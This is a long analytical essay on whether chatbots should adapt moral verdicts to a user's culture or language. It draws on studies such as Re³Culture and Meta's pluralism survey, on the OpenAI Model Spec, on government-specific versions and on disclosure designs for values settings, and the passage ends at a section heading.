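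A steering vector computed from English prompts also made answers more local in the other languages, so a developer could attach a single vector to a culture setting and apply it whatever language the user writes in, as explicit adaptation requires. The model might still reach different verdicts in different languages, since nobody tested whether they would match. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so users of a commercial chatbot could have such a setting only if the company built it in.

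### Newer models and the people they imitate

Yao and colleagues' Re³Culture dataset gives the best evidence on recent models, because it compares them with people who answered the same questions. The abstract reports more than 700 participants, but the detailed count is 924, with 210 in China, 186 each in Japan and South Korea, and 342 in Singapore. Each participant filled in two standard values questionnaires. They then chose questions they considered realistic and culturally important, picked and ranked the values that mattered for each, and wrote an answer. They did this once for their own view and once for what they believed their community expected, producing 6,402 pairs of answers.

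Yao and colleagues had language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, complete the same tasks. The models answered with no cultural instruction, as a representative of a named culture, or as an individual with a given demographic profile. Naming the culture or the profile brought their questionnaire answers closer to people's, but random subsets of real participants still matched the full sample much better than the models did. On the open-ended questions, which are more like what people ask a chatbot, naming the culture did not consistently help. A company that tested a cultural setting only on survey questions could therefore overestimate how well it works for advice.

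The simulated members of a culture varied less than real members did. They were usually more like adults under 45 than like older adults, and in Singapore they were more like Chinese, Malay and Indian participants than like members of smaller groups such as Eurasians. Yao and colleagues recruited for broad coverage and don't claim that their samples match national populations, so these results compare the simulated members only with the participants.

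In nearly every culture, the simulations were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they personally believed. This is partly because the prompt asked for "values and social norms widely shared" in the named culture. But a user who names her country may want something else. One Singaporean participant considered whether a person should stay in the background and not seek the spotlight. The participant put modesty first when answering for the community, but personally put rewarding competence first and didn't list modesty. A model that answered faithfully for "Singapore" could give this participant the community's view instead of their own.

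Differences within a country can be nearly as large as differences between countries. On one of the questionnaires, demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 points per value, compared with 0.354 between the four cultures. Noise in the averages for small groups inflates the first figure, but the country is still only part of the information a model would need.

Some models hardly respond to a named culture. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, asked four models whether people in a specified country (the United States, the Netherlands or China) would recognize statements that express stereotypes. Many stereotypes are familiar in only some countries. When an English prompt named the United States, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the statements that Americans don't recognize. Its answers seem to have depended mostly on the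 stereotype and little on the country. The researchers had switched off its internal reasoning, which may have worsened its performance, and detecting stereotypes is a different task from giving advice.

The language of the prompt still mattered in this experiment, even though the prompt named the culture. Mistral 7B rejected 20.5% of the same statements when prompted in English and 42.2% when prompted in Chinese. Under explicit adaptation, the two figures should be about equal, because the prompt named the United States both times. Spliethöver and colleagues found that prompts in Dutch or Chinese generally gave better results.

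### What should the user be able to name?

Most of these problems come from using a country's name to stand for values. A setting could ask for something else.

| The user names | For example | Accuracy | Effort | Risk of caricature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country | "I live in Turkey" | Good for laws and customs, poor for contested values | One choice | High |
| A tradition | "Answer from a Confucian perspective" | Uncertain, because traditions contain disagreements | One choice, if she knows the tradition | Fairly high |
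| A set of values | "Family loyalty before equal treatment" | Clear in general, unreliable in particular cases | A sentence or a short questionnaire | Lower |
| Her priorities in this case | "I don't want her to feel accused, and the money matters less" | Probably the best | Some thought for each question | Lowest |

A country is the easiest thing for a user to name and the most useful for facts such as the law on paternity tests. But a woman in Istanbul may not want the model to assume that she shares her parents-in-law's view of family honour. If she can only enter "Turkey", she can't get answers that follow Turkish law without such assumptions, so a better setting would let her specify separately where she lives and whose values she wants the answer to reflect.

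Traditions cross borders and languages, which suits emigrants, and they come with written arguments that a model can draw on. The same tradition can support more than one verdict. A Confucian could defend the parents because elders are responsible for the family, or fault them because elders owe kindness to those who depend on them. A model that gives one of these answers without mentioning the other caricatures the tradition, just as it might caricature a country. None of the experiments above steered a model by a tradition, so we can only guess how accurately models would do it.

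If users name values directly, the model doesn't have to guess them from a culture, but those values may still be a poor guide to what users would prioritize in a concrete situation. In Re³Culture, Yao and colleagues tested whether each participant's questionnaire scores on ten basic values predicted which of two values the same person would rank higher in such a situation. The scores were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Some of the error probably comes from the method, since GPT-5.4 had to assign each value that participants had selected to one of the ten. Even so, a chatbot that applied the results of a sign-up values questionnaire to everything would often misjudge its users.

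People's priorities also depend on the subject. Averaged over the four cultures, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but gave self-direction much more weight on personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). The paternity test could fall under family duty or personal choice, and a user might rank conformity and self-direction differently depending on which she has in mind. The word "loyalty" doesn't decide the case either, because it could mean loyalty to the son, who may be supporting another man's child, or to the girlfriend, who may be about to become the mother of a grandchild.

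Asking the user for her priorities in the case at hand avoids most of these inferences. A language model checked participants' answers against the values they had just ranked and rated the two consistent in 95.3% of cases. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell to 84.5%, so the order carried some information beyond the choice of values. This shows that people can state priorities that fit their own answers, but a model given the same ranking might still write an answer they wouldn't accept.

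Choosing values takes the user some effort, though perhaps less than it sounds. The participants chose about three values per question from a list that usually had no more than about a dozen, and they could add their own. A chatbot could show such a list only when a question depends on values. For the paternity test, it might list "protecting the family from a costly mistake", "treating her as an equal" and "letting the couple decide", and ask what matters most. But language models generated the candidate values in Re³Culture, and a list made the same way could leave out the one she cares about, so she would need a field for her own words. If her ranking settles the verdict, the model may add little beyond an argument for what she already thought, and whether that respects or flatters her is a separate question.

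Yao and colleagues also have evidence against having a model learn a user's priorities from the answers she likes, though this would take no effort. In 775 conversations on value-laden or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of users' explanations for preferring a response mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a clear, well-organized defence of the parents may just have liked how it was organized.

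It might be worth keeping the priorities a user has stated for similar questions. In Re³Culture, people's rankings were most alike within the same culture and topic, and they differed more across topics even within a culture. A stored ranking would therefore need a topic label, so that what the user said about her parents-in-law's money doesn't decide a question about her job.

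## Who decides on the adaptation, and what are users told?

A stored ranking of values is the user's own only if she put it there. A chatbot might put family loyalty first in its answer about the paternity test because she asked it to, because the company that trained the model preferred that ranking, because a counselling charity wrote it into its app, or because a government demanded it. She could read the same answer in all four cases.

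| Who chooses | How the choice reaches the model | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as OpenAI | Training and default rules | Only where the developer allows it |
| Deploying organisation, such as a school or an app maker | Instructions added to every conversation | Only where the organisation allows it, or by using another product |
| Government | A law, or an agreement with the developer on a national version | Usually not |
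| User | A sentence in the prompt, or a setting | Yes |

Whether the user knows about an adaptation is a separate question from who chose it. Suppose a chatbot leaves something out and tells the user that the law of her country required this. The adaptation is explicit, because she knows what her answer depends on, but she didn't choose it and can't reverse it. If she instead chose "family loyalty first" two years ago and has forgotten, she no longer knows that the advice depends on her choice.

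### OpenAI's rules for its own models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, are at the top. Below them are system rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, then instructions from developers, instructions from users, and finally guidelines. (By "developer" OpenAI means a business that builds on its models, which the table above calls a deploying organisation.)

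The level also determines what can override a default. Context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats tone and style as guidelines, and truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults. Users can ask for a different point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one unasked, because an explicit instruction keeps the change "transparent and legible".

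This is close to explicit adaptation. Whether it covers the paternity test depends on whether the verdict is a matter of objectivity or style, and a moral verdict isn't clearly either.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company removed most of its detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that style should follow each user's preferences, which vary by language, culture and individual. By contrast, the model shouldn't infer a perspective from what it thinks the user wants to hear, although users and businesses can explicitly ask for one.

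In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes one of the spec's new examples, in which a user who once mentioned being "a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives the arguments of supporters and critics, while the bad one takes the Democratic side without saying so. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization.

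The language of a prompt is much weaker evidence of what a user believes than an outright statement of political loyalty, so if the statement doesn't justify a slanted answer, the language surely doesn't. By that reasoning, a model that condemned the parents in English and defended them in Chinese would be breaking OpenAI's rule. But the example is about news, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the same revision added a default on following relevant social norms. A model might treat deference to parents as one of these norms and side with the parents in Chinese.

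The Spec's limit on what localization can override apparently still stands, since thezvi found the section that contains it unchanged.

OpenAI sets these defaults itself, after some consultation. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and it made changes in response to some of the disagreements, which it chose itself. A worldwide sample of that size includes few people from most countries, so broad agreement could hide strong objections in a particular country.

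The rules describe what OpenAI wants and may not match what its models do. In October, the company acknowledged that current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In March, OpenAI had explained that training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and that no training covers every situation. It also released a set of test scenarios to measure how far models depart from the Spec. The flip rate would test language-triggered adaptation more directly.

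### Schools and businesses

A business that builds an app on a model can add instructions that its users never see. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that users may not know about these instructions and that the business's goals may differ from theirs. If the counselling charity tells the model to favour keeping families together, the girlfriend in the paternity-test story will get advice shaped by that goal, even though the app looks neutral.

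OpenAI's rules on transparency and localization are optional for such businesses and for administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions. The company points out that users can always turn to the consumer version of ChatGPT for a transparent experience, but that only helps users who already suspect that an answer needs checking.

An organisation's choice of adaptation for its users can be reasonable. As part of its ChatGPT Edu work, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. A student revising for an Estonian exam presumably wants the Estonian syllabus and would lose time if she had to ask for it. But she might use the same account to ask about a quarrel with her parents, and her school has much less reason to choose a perspective for that. A school could limit its adaptation to coursework and tell students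 so when they log in. ChatGPT Edu probably counts as an organisational subscription under OpenAI's rules, in which case OpenAI recommends telling users about the adaptation but doesn't require it.

Other developers divide control in similar ways. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lets businesses, which it calls operators, change or restrict Claude's defaults. Users can adjust them further only as far as the operator permits, and an operator can stop users from changing the language of the answers. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. That rule covers refusals, but it doesn't require Claude to tell users when a verdict has been changed. Under Google's published approach to its Gemini app, the model should follow users' instructions and express particular opinions or beliefs only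 if they tell it to, so there too a perspective is supposed to come from a request.

### Governments

A government can restrict what a chatbot tells the public, or it can have a version built for itself. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on 6 February 2026, reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version for the United Arab Emirates. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI officials confirmed only that the version was for the UAE government's use.

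The partners were still working out the details in February, so this is evidence of a plan, not of how a finished chatbot behaves. G42 is also close to the state, as its chairman is a brother of the UAE's president and the government's national security adviser.

The public in the UAE would keep the global version of ChatGPT, which would show a notice wherever Emirati law prohibits content. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might get a message saying that her request violates the law.

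On the same day, OpenAI published its localization policy, in which it promises such notices in every affected response. ChatGPT will tell the user what type of information it removed for legal reasons and why, without revealing the information. It will also mark any information it added. This adaptation is explicit, but a government chooses it and the user cannot turn it off.

The promise covers only information, so the user would not be told if the model changed its verdict on the parents but kept the same facts. OpenAI also makes the promise only for products it offers directly to consumers, so an Emirati civil servant using the government's version might read the monarchy's position without being told whose it is. Some rules apply to every version, including a ban on using the models to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life, but it isn't clear that a one-sided political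 answer would break them.

Changes are also harder to mark when they come from training than when they come from a filter, because a system that blocks a topic can record what it blocked and attach a notice. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets through further training, which changes how the model answers in general and leaves no record of which sentences would have been different without it. To write an accurate notice, OpenAI would have to run the same question through the global model and compare the answers.

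### When the model guesses

When the language of the prompt triggers the adaptation, it is hard to say that anyone chose it, because the developer may never have intended it and the user doesn't know about it. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "implicit personalization" for a model inferring a user's background from how she writes and tailoring its answer to fit. In the paper's example, someone asks what "color" a football is. The American spelling suggests an American football, so the model answers brown. If she had written "colour", it would have described a black and white ball.

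They draw this as a causal graph with two routes from the prompt to the answer:

prompt → meaning of the question → answer

prompt → inferred background → answer

A model personalizes implicitly if changing only the inferred background changes how likely it is to give each answer:

P(answer | do) ≠ P(answer | do)

Here "do" means that the researchers set the background themselves instead of observing it. They can't set it directly inside the model, because nobody knows exactly where the model represents the user's background. So they write many questions in the style of one group, rewrite each in the style of the other without changing its meaning, and compare the answers to the two versions.

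They score the similarity of each pair of written answers from 0 to 1 and count the pairs that fall below a chosen threshold. If the background made no difference, about half would. If 15 of 20 pairs fell below it, the result would pass the usual 5% limit, because chance alone would produce a count that high only about 2% of the time. Six languages make 15 pairs of languages to compare, so they would divide the limit by 15, to 0.33%, and at least 17 of the 20 pairs of answers would have to fall below the threshold.

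For numerical answers, Jin and colleagues test whether the average difference between the paired answers is zero. This would be a poor test for yes-or-no verdicts because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in an average, while the flip rate would count them all.

The graph also assumes that style affects the answer only through the inferred background. That is plausible for a change from "color" to "colour", but less so for a change from English to Hindi. A model that reasons poorly in Hindi could answer differently without having inferred anything about the user. The test can therefore show that an answer depends on language, but not that the model adapted it to the user's inferred background.

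To judge whether personalization is acceptable in a given case, Jin and colleagues propose questions based on three schools of moral philosophy:

- **Benefit.** Does the tailored answer do more good than the untailored one, and for whom?
- **Law.** Does using the person's background for this purpose break any rule, for example on privacy or discrimination?
- **Informed consent.** Would people accept the practice after a wide public discussion, and do users know about it and agree to it?

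They rate adaptation between American and British English as positive for the user, based on her satisfaction with the answer. They rate adapting to a user's socioeconomic background in education as negative. Telling believers in misinformation what they want to hear gets a mixed rating because it satisfies them immediately but harms society.

The favourable rating for the football doesn't easily extend to moral verdicts. When someone asks about a football, her spelling helps the model work out which kind of ball she means, and she will notice immediately if it guesses wrong. The girlfriend who asks about the ultimatum in Chinese means the same ultimatum as she would in English, so her language doesn't clarify the question. She also has no way to notice a wrong guess about her values, since "the parents acted reasonably" looks like an ordinary opinion.

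Satisfaction is a worse measure here too, because a narrator may be pleased to read that he did nothing wrong whether or not it's true. In this respect a moral verdict resembles the misinformation case, although people can disagree about family loyalty without either side having its facts wrong. A hidden change of verdict also lacks the user's consent, whatever its benefits. There could also be legal trouble wherever language stands in for ethnicity or national origin.

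A model can tell users what it has guessed about them. Infobae describes an example from the October 2026 Spec in which a user wants help comparing job offers and has mentioned in the past that she likes predictable hours. The model may use that priority as long as it shows the assumption and lets her correct it. A chatbot could do the same with values. It could say, "I've assumed that you want to stay on good terms with his parents," and the user could reject the assumption in a short reply.

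OpenAI already adapts to a guess about the user's age, and says so publicly. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor and, if so, applies extra safeguards. When the estimate is unclear, users get the teenage version until they prove they are adults. This is easier to defend than guessing someone's culture, because treating a child as an adult can be dangerous and because a document can prove someone's age but not, for example, what the woman in Lyon thinks she owes her parents.

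### What adequate disclosure and control would look like

Disclosure should let the user find out that a perspective affected her answer, who chose it, and what she would have read otherwise. These would be reasonable minimum requirements:

| | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| What the notice contains | The perspective in plain words, who chose it, and whether it changed the verdict or the balance of reasons |
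| When it appears | A short label on every answer while a perspective is active, and a full notice before any answer whose verdict or balance it changed |
| Seeing the default | The complete default answer, one click away and in the same language |
| Switching off | A control in the notice itself, for one question, one topic or everything |
| What nobody can change through the setting | Facts, safety information, legal limits and the developer's fixed rules, all on a public list |

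A full notice for the paternity test might read:

> **Perspective in use: family loyalty first.** You chose this on 3 March for questions about family.
>
> It changed the conclusion of this answer. With this perspective, the parents acted reasonably. Without it, they acted wrongly.
>
> Show the default answer | Turn off for this question | Turn off everywhere | Edit

If the charity had chosen the perspective, the notice would name the charity instead:

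> **Perspective in use: keeping families together.** The charity that runs this app chose this, and you can't turn it off here. It changed the conclusion of this answer.
>
> Show the default answer | Why the charity chose this

The charity may have good reasons to keep the wording of its instructions private, but its users need to know which perspective the model is answering from. The notice OpenAI has promised for legal restrictions already covers omissions and additions, but it would need another line for cases where the law changed the answer's conclusion.

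In the notation used earlier, the full notice should appear whenever

f(question, language, setting) ≠ f(question, language, no setting)

The system can only know this if it answers the question both with and without the user's setting, which costs more and takes longer. It could save money by comparing answers only for questions that depend on values, but it would miss some of them, as GPT-5.2 did when it sorted such questions for Yao and colleagues. The label is permanent so that it reminds the user of her setting even when the system wrongly skips the comparison. In a close case, the default verdict might also change from one attempt to the next. The system should then tell the user that the default has no stable verdict, instead of reporting whichever one came up first.

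The default values, which apply when the cultural setting is off, have to be the same in every language. If a user turned the setting off and got one verdict in Arabic and another in French, the model would still be adapting to the language of her prompt without telling her. Turning the setting off should also stop the model from inferring a cultural setting from earlier conversations. Otherwise, a user who had often mentioned her family's religion might keep getting religious advice after asking for it to stop.

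A user's current request should take priority over a preference she stored earlier. thezvi and Clubic both describe a comparable case in the October 2026 Spec. A user has told ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model checks whether she wants to make an exception and places the order if she confirms. Similarly, if a user whose setting puts loyalty first asks for an answer that ignores the family's interests, the model should give it. It hardly needs to check with her first, because reading another opinion doesn't commit her to anything.

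A cultural setting can reveal a person's religion or their disagreements with relatives, so it should stay out of anything they send to other people. Clubic describes a similar rule in the new Spec. When a user asks for an email to colleagues about changing restaurants, ChatGPT may mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy the user mentioned in another conversation. If the woman in Lyon asks for help with a message to her grandmother, the notice should appear next to the draft, not inside it.

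Some answers shouldn't depend on the perspective a user has chosen. Suppose a woman has chosen one that stresses obedience to husbands, and she asks whether it was her fault that her husband hit her. She should get the same answer and the same emergency contacts as everyone else. Choosing which questions to treat this way is also a value judgment, and the developer makes it for all users. The developer should therefore publish the list of these questions and tell her, in the answer itself, that a fixed rule has overridden the perspective she chose.

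## Do users want adapted values, and would they use a setting?

A values setting with a clear notice and an easy off switch is useful only if people want answers that reflect their values and will bother to choose those values in a setting. Recent surveys have measured whether people want such answers much better than whether they would use the setting.

### What people say when asked

Support looks strongest when researchers ask about cultural alignment directly. Yao and colleagues did this in a questionnaire in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, reported in an appendix to their Re³Culture study. More than 80% of respondents called cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary", and most thought better alignment would make them more willing to use language models for value-laden matters. They also expected to use the models more for ethics, emotional support, problem solving and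 casual chat, often by around 30% or more. Those who avoided models for such purposes mentioned bias, unreliability and a lack of personal context as well as a mismatch with their culture or values.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. "At least somewhat necessary" combines people who would mildly like cultural alignment with people who would insist on it. The appendix doesn't give the number of respondents to the questionnaire, and it pools the four countries, which would hide even a large difference between, for example, Japan and China. It lists the questions with those used to screen applicants for the main study, so the respondents had probably signed up for paid research on culture and AI. Yao and colleagues also build datasets and methods for cultural alignment, and they present the result as evidence that such work is needed.

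Respondents may also have meant different things by cultural alignment. One might want correct facts about local weddings, another the right level of politeness, and a third a different verdict on the paternity test. Only the third wants adapted values. Yao and colleagues don't treat the result as a reason to give models national values either, and write that information about a community can serve as a starting guess when a model knows little about the user but should not override values she has expressed.

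### Limits on what AI should represent

Many people also want parts of their culture kept out of AI. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Google researchers of 5,629 adults in 13 countries, conducted between September 2024 and January 2025. When asked whether any aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools, at least 23% of respondents in every country said yes. These are the answers for eight of the countries.

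| Country | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon (only 56 respondents) | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| United Arab Emirates | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Japan | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| United States | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Brazil | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Mexico | 23% | 41% | 36% |

People in every country mentioned religion and tradition when they explained what they had in mind. A Nigerian respondent wrote "prayers", and some Americans named slavery. Participants also considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result, regardless of how familiar they were with the technology. By that standard, a chatbot that can't answer faithfully from a perspective should say so instead of offering a caricature.

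The survey was about depicting culture, including in images, not about moral advice. A woman who doesn't want a chatbot to compose prayers may still want advice about her marriage that takes her faith seriously. Some of the people who answered yes objected to bad depictions more than to depiction itself. An Indian respondent, for example, named "stereotypical representations of my country".

Another question came closer to the idea of a setting. It was about what a system should do when it is unsure how to depict something cultural, and the options included adding a disclaimer, declining, and offering several versions for the user to choose from. The published analysis doesn't include the answers.

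Van Liemt and colleagues recommend "cultural configuration files" that would make a model more or less likely to refuse depending on the user's locale. Their own results are a reason to doubt such a national preset. A strict rule for Italy would suit many of the 41% who want limits, but it would also apply to the 32% who want none. Most respondents also did not consider country central to their culture. When asked to pick the three most important parts of identity, 48% included religion or tradition and 36% included nationality.

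The samples are less representative than the paper claims. Its table of participants shows that every Nigerian respondent was under 35 and that 55% of the Americans were between 18 and 24.

### What people ask for in their own words

Far fewer people bring up adaptation when nobody suggests it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers wrote when asked to describe, in two to five sentences, how an imaginary AI model should always behave. The responses come from PRISM, a dataset that links people's survey answers to their conversations with language models. The researchers sorted the responses by the values mentioned.

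| Request | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Be truthful | 49% |
| Don't influence users or show bias | 18% |
| Adapt to the situation or the user | 12% |
| Consider different sources and viewpoints | 10% |
| Don't personalise | 1% |

Even the 12% overstates the demand for adapted values. The question invited people to describe how the model should behave in different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling, and many of the requests were about those contexts. Others were about style, including one for Gen Z slang. At least one participant did want adapted values and asked for "responses that align with my religious viewpoints".

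The 12% is therefore compatible with the 80% in Yao and colleagues' questionnaire. Agreeing that something is necessary is easy, while a participant with room for about 40 words will mention only what comes to mind first. Failing to mention customisation doesn't mean opposing it, and only 17 people explicitly rejected it. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that many people would welcome some cultural adaptation but few consider it a priority.

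It is less clear whether the 18% who objected to influence or bias would want a setting. Many wanted the AI to leave decisions to the user, which is compatible with a perspective that users choose and can switch off. Others wanted the AI to be neutral, and might dislike a chatbot that takes sides even at the user's request. Hidden adaptation would probably conflict with both wishes.

Many participants distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked. One wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A setting works the same way, with a default for everyone and exceptions for those who request them. People seem to find this natural, at least for manners.

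Two people who coded the same sample of the study's responses agreed only moderately, and customisation was one of the categories they interpreted differently. All the participants wrote in English, and few came from the Global South, where the mismatch with a model's default values may be greatest. Participants from the Nordic countries and from Central and Eastern Europe were more likely to request customisation, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran many such comparisons without a hypothesis to test.

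### Disagreement inside each country

Asking people to choose between actual answers is less vague than asking what they want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of this kind, which Meta carried out alongside its Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read the material in their local language, except for the half of Indian participants who preferred English to Hindi.

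Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", with four short answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The other three varied along a value dimension, with one answer at each end and one in between. For 70% of the requests, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

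- traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) against secular-rational ones;
- survival values (economic and physical security) against self-expression (individual autonomy and tolerance).

On the first dimension, a traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1. The second dimension used the same scale. A participant's position was the average score of her choices, excluding requests where she chose the ordinary Llama answer.

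In all five countries, most people clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four combinations, such as traditional and self-expressive. The distributions were similar across countries, and the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were everyday and not political. The World Values Survey covers subjects such as abortion and national pride, on which countries differ much more. Countries probably differ more on the paternity test than on a wedding toast, but less than on abortion, so some differences between countries might reappear for moral advice.

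The case against a national preset is easiest to see by dividing up the variation in people's choices:

total variation = differences between countries + differences between people in the same country + differences between one person's choices

A national preset can help only with the first part. If that part is close to zero, the presets for India and France should be the same, and they would fit a traditional woman in Lyon and a secular man in Delhi equally badly. A stored personal setting can also help with the second part, and a choice made for each question can help with all three.

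The survey shows less clearly how much of the variation belongs to the second part. About 14 of each participant's 20 requests concerned the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension if the two were equally common. Americans chose the ordinary Llama answer 61% of the time, which leaves fewer than three other choices per dimension for a typical American. Someone with no preference who picked at random among the other three answers on three requests would have a 37% chance of scoring as traditional, the same chance of scoring as secular, and a 26% chance of landing exactly in the middle. The scores of a country full of such people would have a single peak in the middle, which is roughly what the survey found.

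People picked the Llama answer more often than the 25% expected by chance, so their choices were not random overall. But some may have chosen among the other three for clarity or tone, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Splitting each person's choices in half would show whether those who chose traditional answers in one half also did so in the other. Neither result would favour a national preset, but consistent choices would support a stored personal setting. If the choices were inconsistent, it would be better to ask about each question separately, which would also fit Yao and colleagues' finding that people's priorities change with the topic.

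Zhang and colleagues also gave the requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers were secular-rational and self-expressive, and they matched the positions of only 41% of the participants. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values, although the Indian participants' preferences were much like the other participants'. So for everyday requests, these models seem to have adapted to a national difference that the survey didn't find.

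Demand is harder to measure because the models' answers are so similar. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four ordinary answers from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. A company that tracks which answers its users like would rarely learn that some want traditional ones, because it rarely shows them any. Telling the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, so the models could write traditional answers but usually didn't.

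### From liking an answer to changing a setting

The most relevant behaviour in these studies is how often people in Meta's survey chose the ordinary Llama answer over the three written to express particular values.

| Country | Chose the ordinary answer | Chose one of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 39% |
| Italy | 53% | 47% |
| France | 51% | 49% |
| Brazil | 45% | 55% |
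| India | 35% | 65% |

Many people liked the ordinary answer best, even though its values supposedly suit a minority. It may have been better written, since Llama wrote it as a straightforward reply but wrote the others as a set meant to contrast with one another. It also tended to be secular-rational or self-expressive, so people who liked those values often had two suitable answers to choose from. Still, the figures suggest that plenty of people whose values differ from a model's would be content with its ordinary answer to an everyday request, and that this answer suits Americans better than Indians.

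The share of chatbot users who would change a values setting is likely to be much lower than the 39% reported for Americans or the 65% for Indians. The participants saw all four answers side by side and could pick any of them with equal effort. A chatbot user normally sees one answer, and to change it she has to suspect that another is possible, find the setting and decide what to enter. The participants in Re³Culture did rank their values question by question, but they were paid for it.

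What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes, although truthfulness was the most common request in the survey. Two cases are very few, and the users may not have noticed the errors, but the same could happen with values. A user who wants answers that respect her family's traditions might accept one that ignores them, because it is fluent and she has nothing to compare it with.

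None of these four studies gave people a values setting or tested whether they noticed a disclosure, so the studies don't show how many people would use a setting or read a disclosure. Companies could learn something from their own records, such as how many users write custom instructions and how many of those instructions mention values or religion. But users who leave the instructions box empty might be satisfied with the default, unaware of the box, or unwilling to spend time on it. Evidence from other software would have the same problem, since people who leave a setting unchanged don't necessarily like it.

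### An experiment with real users

A better test would offer the setting in a working chatbot and see what people do. Researchers could recruit existing users in several languages, ask them whether they would want answers from a perspective they had chosen, and then assign them at random to one of three groups:

- **Menu.** The setting is in the preferences menu and starts switched off.
- **Offer.** The chatbot offers the setting the first time a question depends on values, and the user can dismiss the offer.
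- **Required choice.** Before the first such answer, the user has to pick a perspective or "no perspective".

Comparing answers to the first question with later behaviour would show how well stated wishes predict use. Comparing the groups would help to explain any gap. If 5% of the menu group chose a perspective but 60% of those who had to decide did, the menu group's low figure would be mostly due to effort or lack of awareness, not lack of interest. If most of those who had to decide chose "no perspective", demand would be weak.

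The experiment would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% in the menu group and 10% in the offer group. That counts only users who ask at least one question that depends on values. Separate results for Arabic and Hindi would require that many people per group in each language.

A test of the notices has to allow for people sometimes claiming to have seen things that weren't there. After some answers, the chatbot could ask users whether a chosen perspective had changed the conclusion. If 60% said yes when it had changed and the answer included a notice of the change, but 25% also said yes when nothing had changed, the notice would account for only about 35 percentage points. The chatbot could then ask users who noticed the change who had chosen the perspective. Knowing this matters most when a school or charity chose it.

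The researchers would also need to find out whether the setting gave people what they wanted. They could show each user a default and an adapted answer to one of her own questions, in random order and without labels, and ask which fits her values better and, separately, which is more useful. Asking only which answer she prefers would mix the two, a problem Yao and colleagues point out in existing preference data. Six months later, the researchers could ask users to recall their setting before looking it up. Users who got it wrong would have been reading adapted advice without remembering what they had chosen, despite the label on every answer.

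## Does disclosed, user-chosen adaptation answer the consistency objection?

People who use a values setting will sometimes get different verdicts from other users. If the father in the paternity-test story has chosen "family loyalty first", he might read that the ultimatum was reasonable, while his son, who has chosen nothing, reads that it was wrong. Someone who believes that the same question deserves the same moral answer could object that the answers are still inconsistent, even though the difference is now disclosed.

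The consistency objection combines several complaints, and disclosure and choice deal with some of them better than others:

- Users get different verdicts without knowing it.
- The language of the prompt, which triggers the difference, has nothing to do with the case.
- Some standards, such as basic rights, should hold for everyone.
- Verdicts affect people who never chose the setting.
- The model tells people what their group supposedly wants to hear.
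- A model with many settings is harder to audit.

### Hidden and arbitrary differences

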